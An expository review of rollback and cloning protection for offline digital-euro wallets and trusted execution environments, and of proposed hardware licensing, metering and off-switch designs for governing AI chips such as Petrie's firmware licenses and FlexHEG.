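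The deadline is a compromise. If wallets expire after a day, an attacker has little time, but everyone's money stops working during a two-day power cut, which is when offline payments would be most useful. A one-month deadline would cover nearly any power cut but give an attacker much more time. Guiraud and colleagues describe a design by Videira that puts the deadline on the coins instead.

### Cancelling a wallet that is offline

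Once the central bank has identified a double-spender, it can revoke the wallet's certificate, and other devices should then stop accepting its payments. But devices can get the updated list of revoked wallets only when they connect, so a bakery that has been offline since last week can't know about any wallet revoked since then. The revoked wallet won't receive the update either if its owner keeps it offline.

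Fathi and Rahimi allow one exception, for certificates that already have an expiry date. The payee can check the date without contacting anyone. The bank revokes a wallet by not renewing its certificate, but the attacker can keep paying offline devices until the old certificate expires.

The same problem affects lost wallets. Suppose someone reports that their phone fell into a river with 50 euros on it, and the bank refunds them. If the phone is really in a drawer, they can still spend the original 50 euros offline, and the bank can't stop them. Guiraud and colleagues cite a trilemma in which a payment system can have at most two of three properties: offline payments, complete protection from double-spending, and refunds for lost devices. An offline wallet that fully prevents its owner from double-spending therefore can't offer refunds if it is lost, just as lost cash can't be refunded.

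### Prevent, detect or combine

Senn and colleagues sort offline designs by whether they prevent double-spending, detect and punish it, or do both.

| Approach | Examples | What happens when hardware fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Christodorescu and colleagues | The attacker can double-spend offline without limit |
| Detect and sanction | Transferable electronic cash | The design doesn't rely on secure hardware; the bank can identify the double-spender once conflicting coins come back |
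| Combine | Androulaki and colleagues; Beer and colleagues | The attacker can double-spend, but the system can identify them later |

Of the offline designs they classify, only PayOff combines prevention and detection with holding or spending limits.

Detection alone is weak protection for money that strangers accept on sight, because the attacker has already spent the money by the time the bank detects the fraud. It also relies on the threat of punishment, so the bank must know its customers' real identities and be able to reach them. Prevention alone gives no warning if it fails. Combining the two is better than using either alone, but the benefits depend on conflicting payments reaching the central bank. The deadlines matter because an accomplice who never reconnects can delay that evidence.

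### What exists so far

Senn and colleagues' statement that "no system providing offline functionality has been implemented" is too strong if taken literally. They mention GeldKarte in Germany and Quick in Austria, prepaid cards from the 1990s that relied on trusted hardware. Customers could use these cards to pay at terminals but couldn't receive money from another card. Beer and colleagues also wrote a working prototype of PayOff, and Michalopoulos and colleagues ran their protocol on commercial smart cards.

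In the same paper, Senn and colleagues make the narrower claim that nobody has implemented the offline designs they analysed. Because the PayOff prototype exists, even that is true only if "implemented" means a complete system in use. They excluded reports on central bank pilots and launched currencies because these lacked technical detail, so their survey can't show the status of projects such as India's offline e-rupee or the Bank of England's offline trials.

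The European Central Bank (ECB) aims to be ready to issue the digital euro in 2029 if the European Union adopts the necessary law in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB enters next phase of digital euro development* (2026). GeekRadar's *The digital euro’s offline test comes down to the second payment* (2026) reported that euro-area leaders were still pushing to finish that law in late November 2026. The planned pilot would let someone receive five euros offline and pay them to a third person before any of the three phones reconnects. Guiraud and colleagues consider this kind of transferable payment structurally at risk.

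It's less clear what protection the digital euro will have if a secure element is broken. Beer and colleagues found that ECB documents mentioned detecting fraud and double-spending, but that the Commission's proposal overlooked detection because the offline system was to rely on secure elements.

The pilot is due to start in the second half of 2027, with 36 payment providers and a test version of the currency that isn't legal tender. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) gives these details from the ECB's first progress report, published on 2 December 2026. Staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks will make the payments. They can show whether offline payments work in a shop, but they have much less reason than the public to try to break their own wallets.

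## What does a monotonic counter guarantee, and what is it built from?

Spending limits and fraud detection reduce the damage from a broken wallet. Preventing double-spending requires the wallet to load its latest balance every time it starts, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't ensure that by itself. Chockler and Gotsman point out that a TEE protects a program only while it runs, so the saved data can be rolled back once the power is off.

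A monotonic counter closes this gap, under certain conditions. Let *c* be the counter's value. Each saved state carries a number, *n*, and an authentication code that covers both the number and the data. Only the protected program can compute this code. The program follows two rules:

- When it saves, it raises *c* by 1 and writes the new state with *n* = *c*.
- When it loads, it accepts a state only if the authentication code is valid and *n* = *c*.

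The hardware prevents *c* from decreasing, so once the counter has passed a state's number, the program will always reject that state. In the same way, the 50-euro wallet rejected file 7 once its counter had reached 8.

A program with thousands of files can use a single counter. To do this it needs a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short value, and for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program hashes each file, hashes those results together, adds the counter's current value and signs the combination. If someone then changes a file or restores an older version of it, the files' combined hash no longer matches the signed one.

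The guarantee holds only if the owner can't reset the counter or substitute another one. In *CRISP*, a system that protects the files of cloud programs from rollback, Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) assume that nobody can tamper with the counter. They also assume that a trusted party sets it up and ties it to a key, so that the program can detect a replacement. With a counter, somebody therefore still has to protect a few bytes of a device's storage, but not all of it.

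### Two copies of one program

Whether a counter prevents cloning depends on when the program checks it. Suppose the owner starts two copies of the wallet program while the counter is at 7. Both load file 7 and pass the check, so each has a balance of 50 euros in memory. If the program checks the counter only at startup, both copies can pay. If each copy instead raises the counter before it pays, and continues only if the new value is 8, one of them will get 9 and stop.

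Some designers protect their applications against rollback but leave them open to cloning. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications built on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE in many Intel processors, and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 used a monotonic counter and were safe from rollback. SGX lets whoever controls the operating system start as many copies of a protected program as the machine has room for, and every copy gets the same key to the saved data.

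One surveyed application, Proof of Luck, prevents cloning by reserving every counter on the machine when it starts. A second copy can't start because no counters are left, but neither can any other program that needs one.

### A power cut between two writes

Saving a state means updating the counter in protected hardware and writing the state itself, usually to ordinary storage. The power can fail between the two writes, and an owner who wants to cheat can cut it on purpose. Suppose this happens while the wallet is changing from "50 euros, number 7" to "0 euros, number 8".

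| Order of writes | What the power cut leaves | What the wallet does on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Counter, then file | Counter at 8, newest file numbered 7 | Refuses every file |
| File, then counter | Counter at 7, new file numbered 8, perhaps a copy of file 7 | Refuses file 8 but accepts file 7 |

If the wallet raises the counter before saving its new state, a power cut between the two steps locks the wallet permanently. In *Memoir*, a 2011 design for protecting saved states, Parno, Lorch and colleagues explain that the counter will then always be ahead of any state the computer can supply. The attacker gains nothing, but an honest customer whose battery dies at that moment loses 50 euros.

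If the wallet writes file 8 first and crashes before raising the counter, file 7 still works. If the wallet has already sent the payment, an owner who kept a copy of file 7 could spend the money again. The wallet can prevent this by waiting until the counter has risen to send the payment. But if the phone has overwritten file 7, an honest owner is locked out again, because file 8 doesn't match the counter. Hartono and colleagues report that a crash at this point would stop a program protected by their system from restarting.

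A more forgiving rule would let the wallet accept a file one number behind the counter and repeat the interrupted payment. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) points out that the wallet can't tell an accident from an attack. An owner could pay the bookseller, cut the power, restore file 7 and ask for a payment to the baker. The number 7 shows how many times the wallet has saved its state, but not whom it was paying when the power went off.

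### Repeating the same request safely

Memoir replaces the number with a summary of every request the program has received. Let H₇ be the summary after seven requests, and let r₈ be the eighth, "pay the bookseller 50 euros". The new summary is

H₈ = Hash(H₇ ‖ r₈),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. The summary is always the same short length, so it fits in the small protected memory that would otherwise hold the counter. A payment then takes four steps:

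1. The phone saves the request r₈ to ordinary storage, alongside the current file, which carries the tag H₇.
2. The protected program checks that the file's tag matches the summary in protected memory. It computes H₈ and writes it there.
3. The program carries out the request and returns the signed payment, together with a new file tagged H₈.
4. The phone saves the new file.

Suppose the power fails after the second step. The protected memory contains H₈, but the newest file has the tag H₇. When the phone restarts, it gives the program the old file and the saved request. The program hashes H₇ with r₈, gets H₈ and can safely carry out the request again. If the owner substitutes a request to pay the baker, the hash doesn't match H₈ and the program rejects the request.

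Repeating a request is safe only if it gives the same result each time. Parno and colleagues therefore require the protected program to be deterministic, so that the same state and request always give the same output. The program must compute any random numbers from a starting value in its saved state, and it must get the time of day from the request. A repeated payment is then identical to the original, so the bookseller's device can recognise it as a copy.

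The order of the second and third steps also matters. Parno and colleagues consider a program that checks passwords and takes longer when the password is wrong. If the program updated the protected memory only at the end, an attacker could cut the power whenever the answer took too long, then try another password as if the failed attempt had never happened.

Some payment protocols also resend a lost message without letting the payer redirect it, and Memoir applies the same rule to any deterministic program and any crash. Parno and colleagues checked Memoir more thoroughly than is usual for such a design, writing machine-checked proofs that it keeps the state from going backwards. Their working version added 76 milliseconds per request. The proofs assume that the attacker can't read the computer's memory or processor by physical means.

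*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) addresses the same problem for SGX and similar systems. It requires a protected program, after an interruption, either to recover from its last stored state or to stop if it detects tampering with that state. Brandenburger and colleagues describe Ariadne as a layer on top of hardware counters that, like Memoir, commits each change in two phases and replays a request after a crash. It therefore also needs deterministic operations.

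Under either design, an owner who loses both the newest file and the previous one in a crash is still locked out.

### TPMs, SGX, phone storage and fuses

In their simplest form, all of these schemes write to protected memory every time the state changes. How well that works depends on the hardware.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip found in many computers. According to Parno and colleagues, its specification requires at least four monotonic counters, but each has to support only one increment every five seconds. A TPM also has permanent memory that Memoir can use instead. At the time, most TPMs had only 1,280 bytes of it, some already taken. Manufacturers expected this memory to survive only about 100,000 writes, so one write a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours.

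Intel offered monotonic counters with early versions of SGX. The counters were in the computer's chipset, outside the processor that ran the protected program. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, found that these counters could rise at most 20 times a second. A program might also have to wait for an earlier increment to finish, so in practice it could save its state about 13 times a second. Frequent use also wore the counters out. Briongos and colleagues write that hardware counters are not available to SGX programs in the cloud, where people now mainly use SGX.

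Many phones have a replay-protected memory block, a small area in the storage chip with its own counter. Christodorescu and colleagues relied on this kind of memory in the Visa payment design. The processor and the storage chip share a secret key, which the manufacturer sets once. To write, the processor sends the data and the counter's current value, with an authentication code that covers both. The storage chip checks the code and the value, stores the data and raises the counter. If the owner records that write and sends it again later, the chip refuses it because the value no longer matches the counter. To read, the processor sends a nonce, which the storage chip includes in its signed reply.

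This block can hold data as well as a count. If a wallet's entire state fit inside the block, the wallet wouldn't need a matching file in ordinary storage, which should remove the gap between the two writes.

Hartono and colleagues compare the three kinds of hardware. The last column of the table below shows their write limits multiplied by their write times, which is how long each counter would last if a program raised it continuously.

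| Counter | Number of increments | Time to increment | Time to read | Lifetime in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1–3 days |
| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 2–10 hours |
| Replay-protected memory block | About 4.3 billion | 20 ms | 3.8 ms | 2.7 years |

The figure of 4.3 billion is the largest number that fits in 32 bits, so it probably reflects the size of the counter rather than a test of how long the memory lasts.

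All three are good enough for a wallet. Someone who made 20 payments a day would take 41 years to use up 300,000 increments, and a quarter-second wait is short compared with the 4.8 seconds that a payment took on the smart cards of Michalopoulos and colleagues. Brandenburger and colleagues likewise consider a delay of several milliseconds acceptable for controlling the use of copyrighted material, but too long for a busy server. The limits are much tighter for a program that saves a running total, which would use up 300,000 increments in three and a half days if it saved once a second.

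An eFuse or antifuse can change only once, so a row of 64 unused ones can serve as a counter that goes up to 64. No power cut or software fault can lower it. It suits rare events such as firmware updates, which it records so that the device will refuse older versions. It can't record every payment, because the device would run out of fuses, and an AI chip has room for only a limited number.

### Raising the counter less often

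Because counters are slow and wear out, several designs use them only when a program starts or stops. Parno and colleagues built a second version of Memoir that keeps its running summary in one of the TPM's registers. A program can update the register without wearing out the permanent memory, but the register resets to zero whenever the computer restarts, so a routine copies the summary into permanent memory just before a shutdown. This takes only two permanent writes each time the computer starts, and they estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years.

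An owner could cut the power before the routine runs, wiping the register and leaving only the old summary. To prevent this, the program sets a permanent bit while the register is in use. If the computer restarts with the bit set and the register at zero, the program will not run. The computer therefore needs a backup power supply that gives the routine time to finish, because otherwise an ordinary power cut would also lock the program.

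Gregor and colleagues accept the same compromise in Palaemon, a service that stores keys and protects other programs from rollback. One of the cases that led them to build it resembles the licensing of AI chips. A company supplied machine-learning software to a customer, who ran it on air-gapped computers to produce models from private data. The company might want to limit how many models the customer produced, but the customer could get around a limit by restoring the software to an earlier state.

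Palaemon stores a version number, *v*, in its database and starts only if *v* equals a hardware counter, *c*. It then raises *c* by 1 before accepting any work, and raises *v* to match only when it shuts down properly. If *v* and *c* are both 7 at the start, they are 7 and 8 while the service runs, so restarting it from a saved copy fails because the numbers don't match. The counter also exposes cloning, because if raising it gives 9 instead of 8, another copy must already be running.

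While Palaemon is running, it can record changes as fast as its database allows, but any crash leaves the numbers unequal. Gregor and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a crash as an attack. They expect well-maintained servers with backup power, and another copy of the service to take over after a failure. An offline wallet has no second copy, and a design that allowed one would need another way to prevent cloning.

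Hartono and colleagues keep the counter in regular use, but let a program group many changes under one increment. This is faster, but an attacker can still undo any changes that the counter doesn't yet cover. A program can wait until the counter covers its changes, and a wallet would have to do so before releasing each payment.

### Counters kept by other machines

When local hardware is too slow or has no counter, a group of machines can keep the record. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) argue in *ROTE* that a single machine can't prevent rollback efficiently, so they have several SGX processors assist one another. An attacker who restores an old state on one machine fails because the others hold more recent information. Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat the system only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. In Hartono and colleagues' comparison,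 a group of four ROTE servers takes 1 to 3 milliseconds to record an increment, with no limit on the number of writes.

ROTE's condition is most reassuring when different people control the machines, because someone who owns all of them could in principle reset them together.

Lightweight Collective Memory, by Brandenburger and colleagues, has the users keep the record instead. Several clients use a program in a server's TEE, and each client stores a small, fixed amount of information about the operations it has seen. Every reply includes a sequence number for the latest operation and a second number that shows how far the other clients have confirmed the same history. If the server restores an old state and shows it to one client, that client's history splits from everyone else's. The server must then keep the two histories apart forever, because a client that sees both will detect the fraud.

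This works for a group of colleagues who share a database. Brandenburger and colleagues assume that the clients are honest and trust one another, and that only the server may cheat. In an offline payment, the wallet's owner takes the place of the untrusted server, and the shops are the clients. A shop could catch a rollback only if it had written down the wallet's last sequence number on an earlier visit, or was in touch with a shop that had.

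Later systems extend the same idea to the cloud. Nimble, which Burke and colleagues list alongside Memoir, ROTE and Ariadne, provides rollback protection as a service that other programs can call. In *HarborMaster*, Mishra, Thomas and colleagues aim to detect rollback in large clusters of TEEs without slowing normal work. They say earlier systems slowed it by adding coordination between machines or writing much longer logs.

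All of these systems need a network connection when the state changes or soon afterwards, but an offline wallet is meant to work without one. If the wallet could reach three other machines to confirm that its balance was the latest, it could probably reach the bank, and the shop wouldn't need an offline payment.

Brandenburger and colleagues object to hardware counters mainly because the counters tie a program to one machine, which makes it hard for a cloud company to move work between servers. This is an advantage for an offline wallet, because the money is supposed to stay on one device until the owner spends it, and a balance that could move easily to a second device would be easier to clone.

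### What current hardware offers

Cloud companies have been the main customers for TEEs in recent years, and newer TEEs are designed with them in mind. Burke and colleagues note that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, which can protect an entire virtual machine, have no trusted counters. Anyone who wants rollback protection on them has to add a TPM, another security module or an outside counter service.

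Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, also write that "commercial TEEs rarely offer such counters". They built Keyfort, a set of additions to the firmware of TEEs that use RISC-V, a processor design that anyone can build on. They had cars in mind, where an owner might try to avoid paying for a subscription feature or remove a speed limit. Carmakers might charge for some features by the hour, so Keyfort also measures how long a protected program has been running, using a clock that the operating system can't change.

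Keyfort keeps its monotonic counters in software, within the firmware layer that enforces the TEE's protections. A protected program can create a counter, read it and raise it, but can't lower it. On a small RISC-V computer, using a counter added 0.88% to 1.63% to the time to save or load a 16-byte state, and less than 0.01% for a one-megabyte state. Each counter takes 24 bytes of memory. Because the counters are in ordinary working memory while the device is on, they avoid the delays and wear of the hardware in the table.

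The firmware also limits cloning by counting the running copies of each program and, by default, blocking a second one. A program can request a higher limit, which the attestation includes so that an outside party can see it. The firmware also blocks older versions of a program once a newer one has been installed, which prevents an owner from going back to software with a known flaw.

These protections last only until the device restarts, unless the firmware can save its own records safely. If the owner could roll back the firmware's data, its counters would return to their old values along with the programs that rely on them. Wilde and colleagues therefore store the list of software versions in a replay-protected memory block, which they say many vehicles already have, and recommend storing the counters in similar memory. They assume that an attacker can't compromise the firmware or the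 hardware, even if the attacker is the car's owner.

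## How would a chip enforce a license without a connection?

For AI chips, an equivalent of Keyfort exists only in proposals. Each proposal combines a license, a meter and a throttling action, which slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. These terms come from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation.

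A license limits different kinds of work depending on what the chip's meter counts. O'Gara and colleagues list the time the chip has been switched on, the energy it has used, the number of multiplications, and the data it has moved to and from memory. Counting arithmetic operations would capture almost any AI work, while counting traffic between chips would mainly capture jobs spread across many chips, such as large training runs. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for most of these quantities. But Ansari points out that they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces, so they would be a weak meter against an owner who wanted a low reading.

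The throttling action could stop the chip completely or only restrict it. In the RAND proposal, as Ansari reports it, a chip without a valid license would fall back to 1% of its performance, much as Intel On Demand withholds features that a customer hasn't paid for. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, which is far too little for frontier training but still useful.

### Petrie's firmware design

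In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. The design only has to switch a chip on or off, so the meter doesn't need to distinguish AI training from other work, such as a weather simulation.

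Each license is a small file with four parts:

| Part of the license | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Device ID of one chip | Using the same license on thousands of chips |
| License ID, which rises with each new license | Using the same license twice on one chip |
| Number of clock cycles allowed | Running indefinitely |
| Regulator's signature over the other three | Forging a license or editing a genuine one |

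The chip would enforce it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, Secure Boot checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The regulator's public key is inside that firmware, so the owner can't replace it with a different key.
2. The firmware looks for a license in the chip's storage. It checks that the device ID matches, that the license ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the number of cycles is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature is valid.
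3. If any check fails, the chip reports that it needs a license and refuses to compute. If they all pass, the firmware permanently records the license ID and then adds the cycles to the allowance.
4. While the chip works, the firmware subtracts cycles from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

The order of the two actions in the third step matters for the same reason that a wallet saves a debit before releasing the payment. An owner who cuts the power between the two actions loses a license instead of gaining a free one.

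If each license ID must be higher than the last, the chip has to store only one number instead of a list of every license it has used. But licenses then work only in order, so an owner who loads license 6 before license 5 can never use license 5.

An owner might also try to reinstall older firmware that has no licensing. Many chips permanently store a minimum version number to prevent this. For chips already in use, somebody has to install the new firmware and raise that minimum. Petrie suggests that the chip could then prove the change to the regulator by attestation. This doesn't help with chips that have already been smuggled, because the smuggler has no reason to install the update.

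Petrie is less specific about the meter and the halt. The firmware could compare several readings and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed, which would make it harder to tamper with any one of them. It could also tie the check on the allowance to an operation the chip performs constantly. Petrie writes that how to stop an owner from disabling the halt would depend on the implementation.

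### Why the record goes into fuses

The chip must keep a record of the highest license ID it has used, even when the power is off. Ordinary flash memory would preserve this record, but the owner could replace it with an older copy, even if the record was signed.

Petrie therefore prefers to record licenses in one-time-writable eFuses. Chips that block old firmware already need this kind of permanent storage for the minimum version number. An attacker who could reset that storage could load old firmware that has no licensing, so storing licenses there too adds no new weak point.

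A firmware update can't add fuses to a finished chip, so the design is limited to those the manufacturer left blank. Petrie guesses that these might hold tens or hundreds of bits. NVIDIA's public description of the H100 implies that the chip has suitable storage but doesn't specify how much of it is free.

A set of 100 fuses can record at most 100 licenses, because each new license has to use up at least one fresh fuse. Ordinary memory can count to about 10^30 with 100 bits because it can switch bits back off. Counting from 7 (0111 in binary) to 8 (1000), for example, means switching three bits off, and a blown fuse can't be reset.

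Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. Petrie doesn't give a clock speed, but at 1.7 billion cycles a second the license would last

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A hundred such licenses would keep a chip running for 681 days, a little under two years. The table shows how long a chip could run with different numbers of spare fuses, and how long each license would have to last for the chip to run for five years.

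| Spare fuses | Total running time with 10^15-cycle licenses | License length needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 204 days | 61 days |
| 100 | 681 days | 18 days |
| 300 | 5.6 years | 6 days |

Petrie proposes issuing larger licenses less often if fuses are scarce. But a regulator that decided to stop a chip would then have to wait longer for the chip's current license to run out. With 30 fuses and 61-day licenses, the wait could be two months, even if the owner had no other licenses in reserve.

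A chip can store several licenses so that it doesn't have to stop between them, which means an owner who expected trouble could save them up. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licenses, regulators could ask for attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a related problem with counting cycles instead of days, which is that an operator can secretly leave a chip idle and save the usage for later. Usage reports might reduce that risk.

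### Why a power cut wastes the rest of the license

In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. If the power fails one day into a 6.8-day license, the owner loses the other 5.8 days.

The firmware can't safely save the remaining allowance. If it wrote "5.8 days left" to flash memory, the owner could roll that record back too. Fuses would prevent this, but recording each hour of use would use up 100 fuses in about four days. Petrie notes that keeping the balance would require permanent memory that only the chip can rewrite. Some phones have storage like this, but a firmware update can't install it.

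Each restart also uses up a fuse, because the chip needs a new license. The running times in the table therefore apply only if the chip never loses power. A chip that restarted every day would use up 100 fuses in 100 days. A regulator could replace an honest operator's lost license but could not restore the fuse.

Petrie's alternative for chips with no suitable storage is to have the chip generate a request containing random data each time it starts. The owner sends the request to the regulator, who signs and returns it, and the chip then runs for a set number of operations. The random data acts as a nonce (a value used only once), so the chip doesn't need to store a record of used licenses.

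### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the firmware design, a single successful attack on the license check would unlock the whole chip. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into future AI chips. Each block checks its own licenses and controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work.

One block might contain a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of the data's address, and another might do some of the chip's additions. A block without a valid license stops working. Because a fault in any part of the chip can spoil a computation's result, an attacker would have to bypass most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

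A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers up. To get a license, each block generates a 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces and sends them out, probably through the owner. The regulator, or another authority, signs a license for each nonce, and the chip delivers the licenses to the right blocks. Each block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs.

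The circuits that carry these messages around the chip don't need special protection. If they altered a license, the signature check would fail, and if they delivered it to the wrong block, the nonce wouldn't match. The blocks contain no secret key for an attacker to extract, because they need only the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the wiring.

Petrie estimates that a compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors, and that the rest of the block adds very little. Ten thousand blocks would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie acknowledges that fitting them into a chip's layout could still complicate its design, and that a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner from using the chip.

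This design doesn't need a monotonic counter, because the block saves no record that an owner could roll back to. When the chip loses power, the block loses its allowance and its nonce. An owner who kept the old license can't reuse it, because it works only with the old nonce, which the block will almost certainly never generate again.

Petrie also sketches several variants, so that a chip could contain a mixture and no single flaw would unlock all of it. One is for use if the random number generator turns out to be untrustworthy. Its nonce combines the block's ID with a count, stored in antifuses, of the licenses the block has used. Daily licenses for five years would use 1,825 antifuses, so Petrie allows 2,000 in each block. That is many more than the spare fuses Petrie expects on an existing chip, but the designer of a new chip can include as many as fit. The weakness is that writing to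 an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to cut off that supply.

Another variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer gives each block 10,000 secret bits and gives the regulator a copy. A nonce selects 50 of those bits, and the license consists of their values. After about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half of the secret, so a new request would typically include 25 unknown bits, which have 2^25 (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block enforced a one-second wait between guesses, trying them all would take about a year.

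### Licenses in advance and licenses on request

Petrie's two main designs make different demands on the chip and on its owner.

| | Issued in advance and checked against a counter | Issued in reply to a nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | License goes in | Nonce comes out, license goes in |
| What the chip must remember with the power off | The highest license ID it has used | Nothing about past licenses |
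| Can the owner store licenses for later? | Yes | No, because each one fits only a current nonce |
| After a power cut | The chip loads the next stored license | The chip waits for a new license |
| What limits the number of licenses | The supply of fuses | Nothing on the chip |

Neither type needs an internet connection, since a physical drive could carry the license to an air-gapped chip, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. But if the license is a reply to a nonce, somebody has to copy the nonces onto a drive, take them to a place with a connection, and bring back the licenses.

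The amount of data is small. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kilobytes, close to Petrie's rough figure of 10 kilobytes per chip. The nonces from 100,000 such chips would fit on a memory stick. The operator of an air-gapped site may still object, because encrypted stolen data would also look like a file of random numbers. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, would work for licenses issued in advance but not for licenses on request.

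Normally, a chip could request its next license before the current one ran out. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days, so an operator has time to repair a broken connection or find another route. That wouldn't help after a power cut, when every block resets to zero and the whole site has to wait for the round trip.

The same feature makes theft less attractive. A thief has to unplug a chip to move it, so a chip with security blocks would arrive with no allowance. The thief would then have to ask the regulator for more. Under the firmware design, a thief who also took the owner's stored licenses for that chip could keep using it until those licenses ran out.

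Licenses issued in advance are more convenient for an honest operator in an isolated building, as long as the chip has a counter the owner can't reset. Licenses issued on request don't need that counter and give the regulator tighter control, but the operator depends on a quick reply.

### A second processor to watch the first

Both of Petrie's designs limit how long a chip runs, whatever it is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip, or a group of them, in an enclosure with a smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through or past this processor on their way in and out, and it could block the chip if the work broke a rule.

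That would allow much more selective licenses. For instance, a chip might run ordinary work freely but need a license for a very large training run. Petrie and colleagues also describe licenses for general use, which would act as an off-switch in the same way as Offline Licensing.

To apply a limit to a whole training run, the processors have to add up the work of many chips without counting any of it twice. *Technical Options*, the companion to their report, gives an example. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

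Under the proposed solution, each guarantee processor would keep a separate entry for every chip whose work contributed to its data. Chip B's log would read "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". When the log came back with the result, A's processor would compare it with its own, keep the higher figure for each chip, and get the correct total. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange during training.

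A developer could try to get around the limit by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back as if it were new data. *Technical Options* suggests that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or that the processors could reject large amounts of data until it was several months old. If each run were limited to 10^26 operations and the delay was three months, reaching 10^27 operations in this way would take around 30 months.

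The guarantee processor would measure the time since its last license, using a protected clock or a count of cycles. Each license could also specify the oldest firmware version allowed, so an owner who refused an update would eventually be unable to use the chip. With three-month licenses, the owner could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licenses would reduce that delay but make more work for operators.

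A chip might still work in limited ways after its license expired. Petrie and colleagues discuss a "baseline ruleset" that would always permit some harmless uses, such as running an approved model or working in a small cluster. Its purpose is similar to that of RAND's 1% fallback, but it restricts the kind or scale of work instead of the speed. It would also prevent the license issuer from shutting an owner down completely. But the owner could never be forced to give up the baseline ruleset, so nobody could reliably close a loophole found in it.

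*Technical Options* includes in its list of parts a small secure memory that can detect changes to a larger, less trusted one. Rollback protection normally uses this arrangement, and it should let the guarantee processor keep its records through a power cut, which Petrie's firmware can't do on existing chips. The enclosure would have sensors and a battery to keep them working when the chip was unplugged. If they detected an attempt to break in, the enclosure could erase the processor's keys or permanently disable the AI chip, for example by setting off large numbers of antifuses inside it.

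Ansari objects mainly that this design relies on one processor, so a successful attack on that processor would defeat the whole design. The security blocks avoid this weakness, but they are spread across the chip with no sealed boundary around them. Ansari recommends adapting the existing performance counters for regulation within a country, where operators are likely to cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

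*Technical Options* estimates that encrypting an H100's traffic with the wider network would take work equal to about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting its fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3%. These are rough calculations for encryption alone, and nobody has measured the delay on a real system. Still, Ansari goes slightly too far in writing that the published literature has not yet addressed how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

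### What has been built

A small part of FlexHEG has been prototyped. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, for less than $5,000 a unit. By April 2025, *Technical Options* referred to an existing prototype that measured a chip's power use in detail. Its builders never intended it to meet the full security requirements. It shows that a separate device can observe an AI chip from outside, but not that such a device can enforce a license against the owner's wishes.

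In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. The mechanisms most relevant to chip licenses all fell into the third group, for plausible ideas without a working prototype:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
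| Licenses enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling a chip by withholding its license | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Verified claims from a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |

Ansari based these ratings on published work, without testing any hardware, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings could therefore miss a chip company's private project. They still suggest that Petrie's timetable for the firmware version was too optimistic. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that, in the best case, chips could be using the system within a year.

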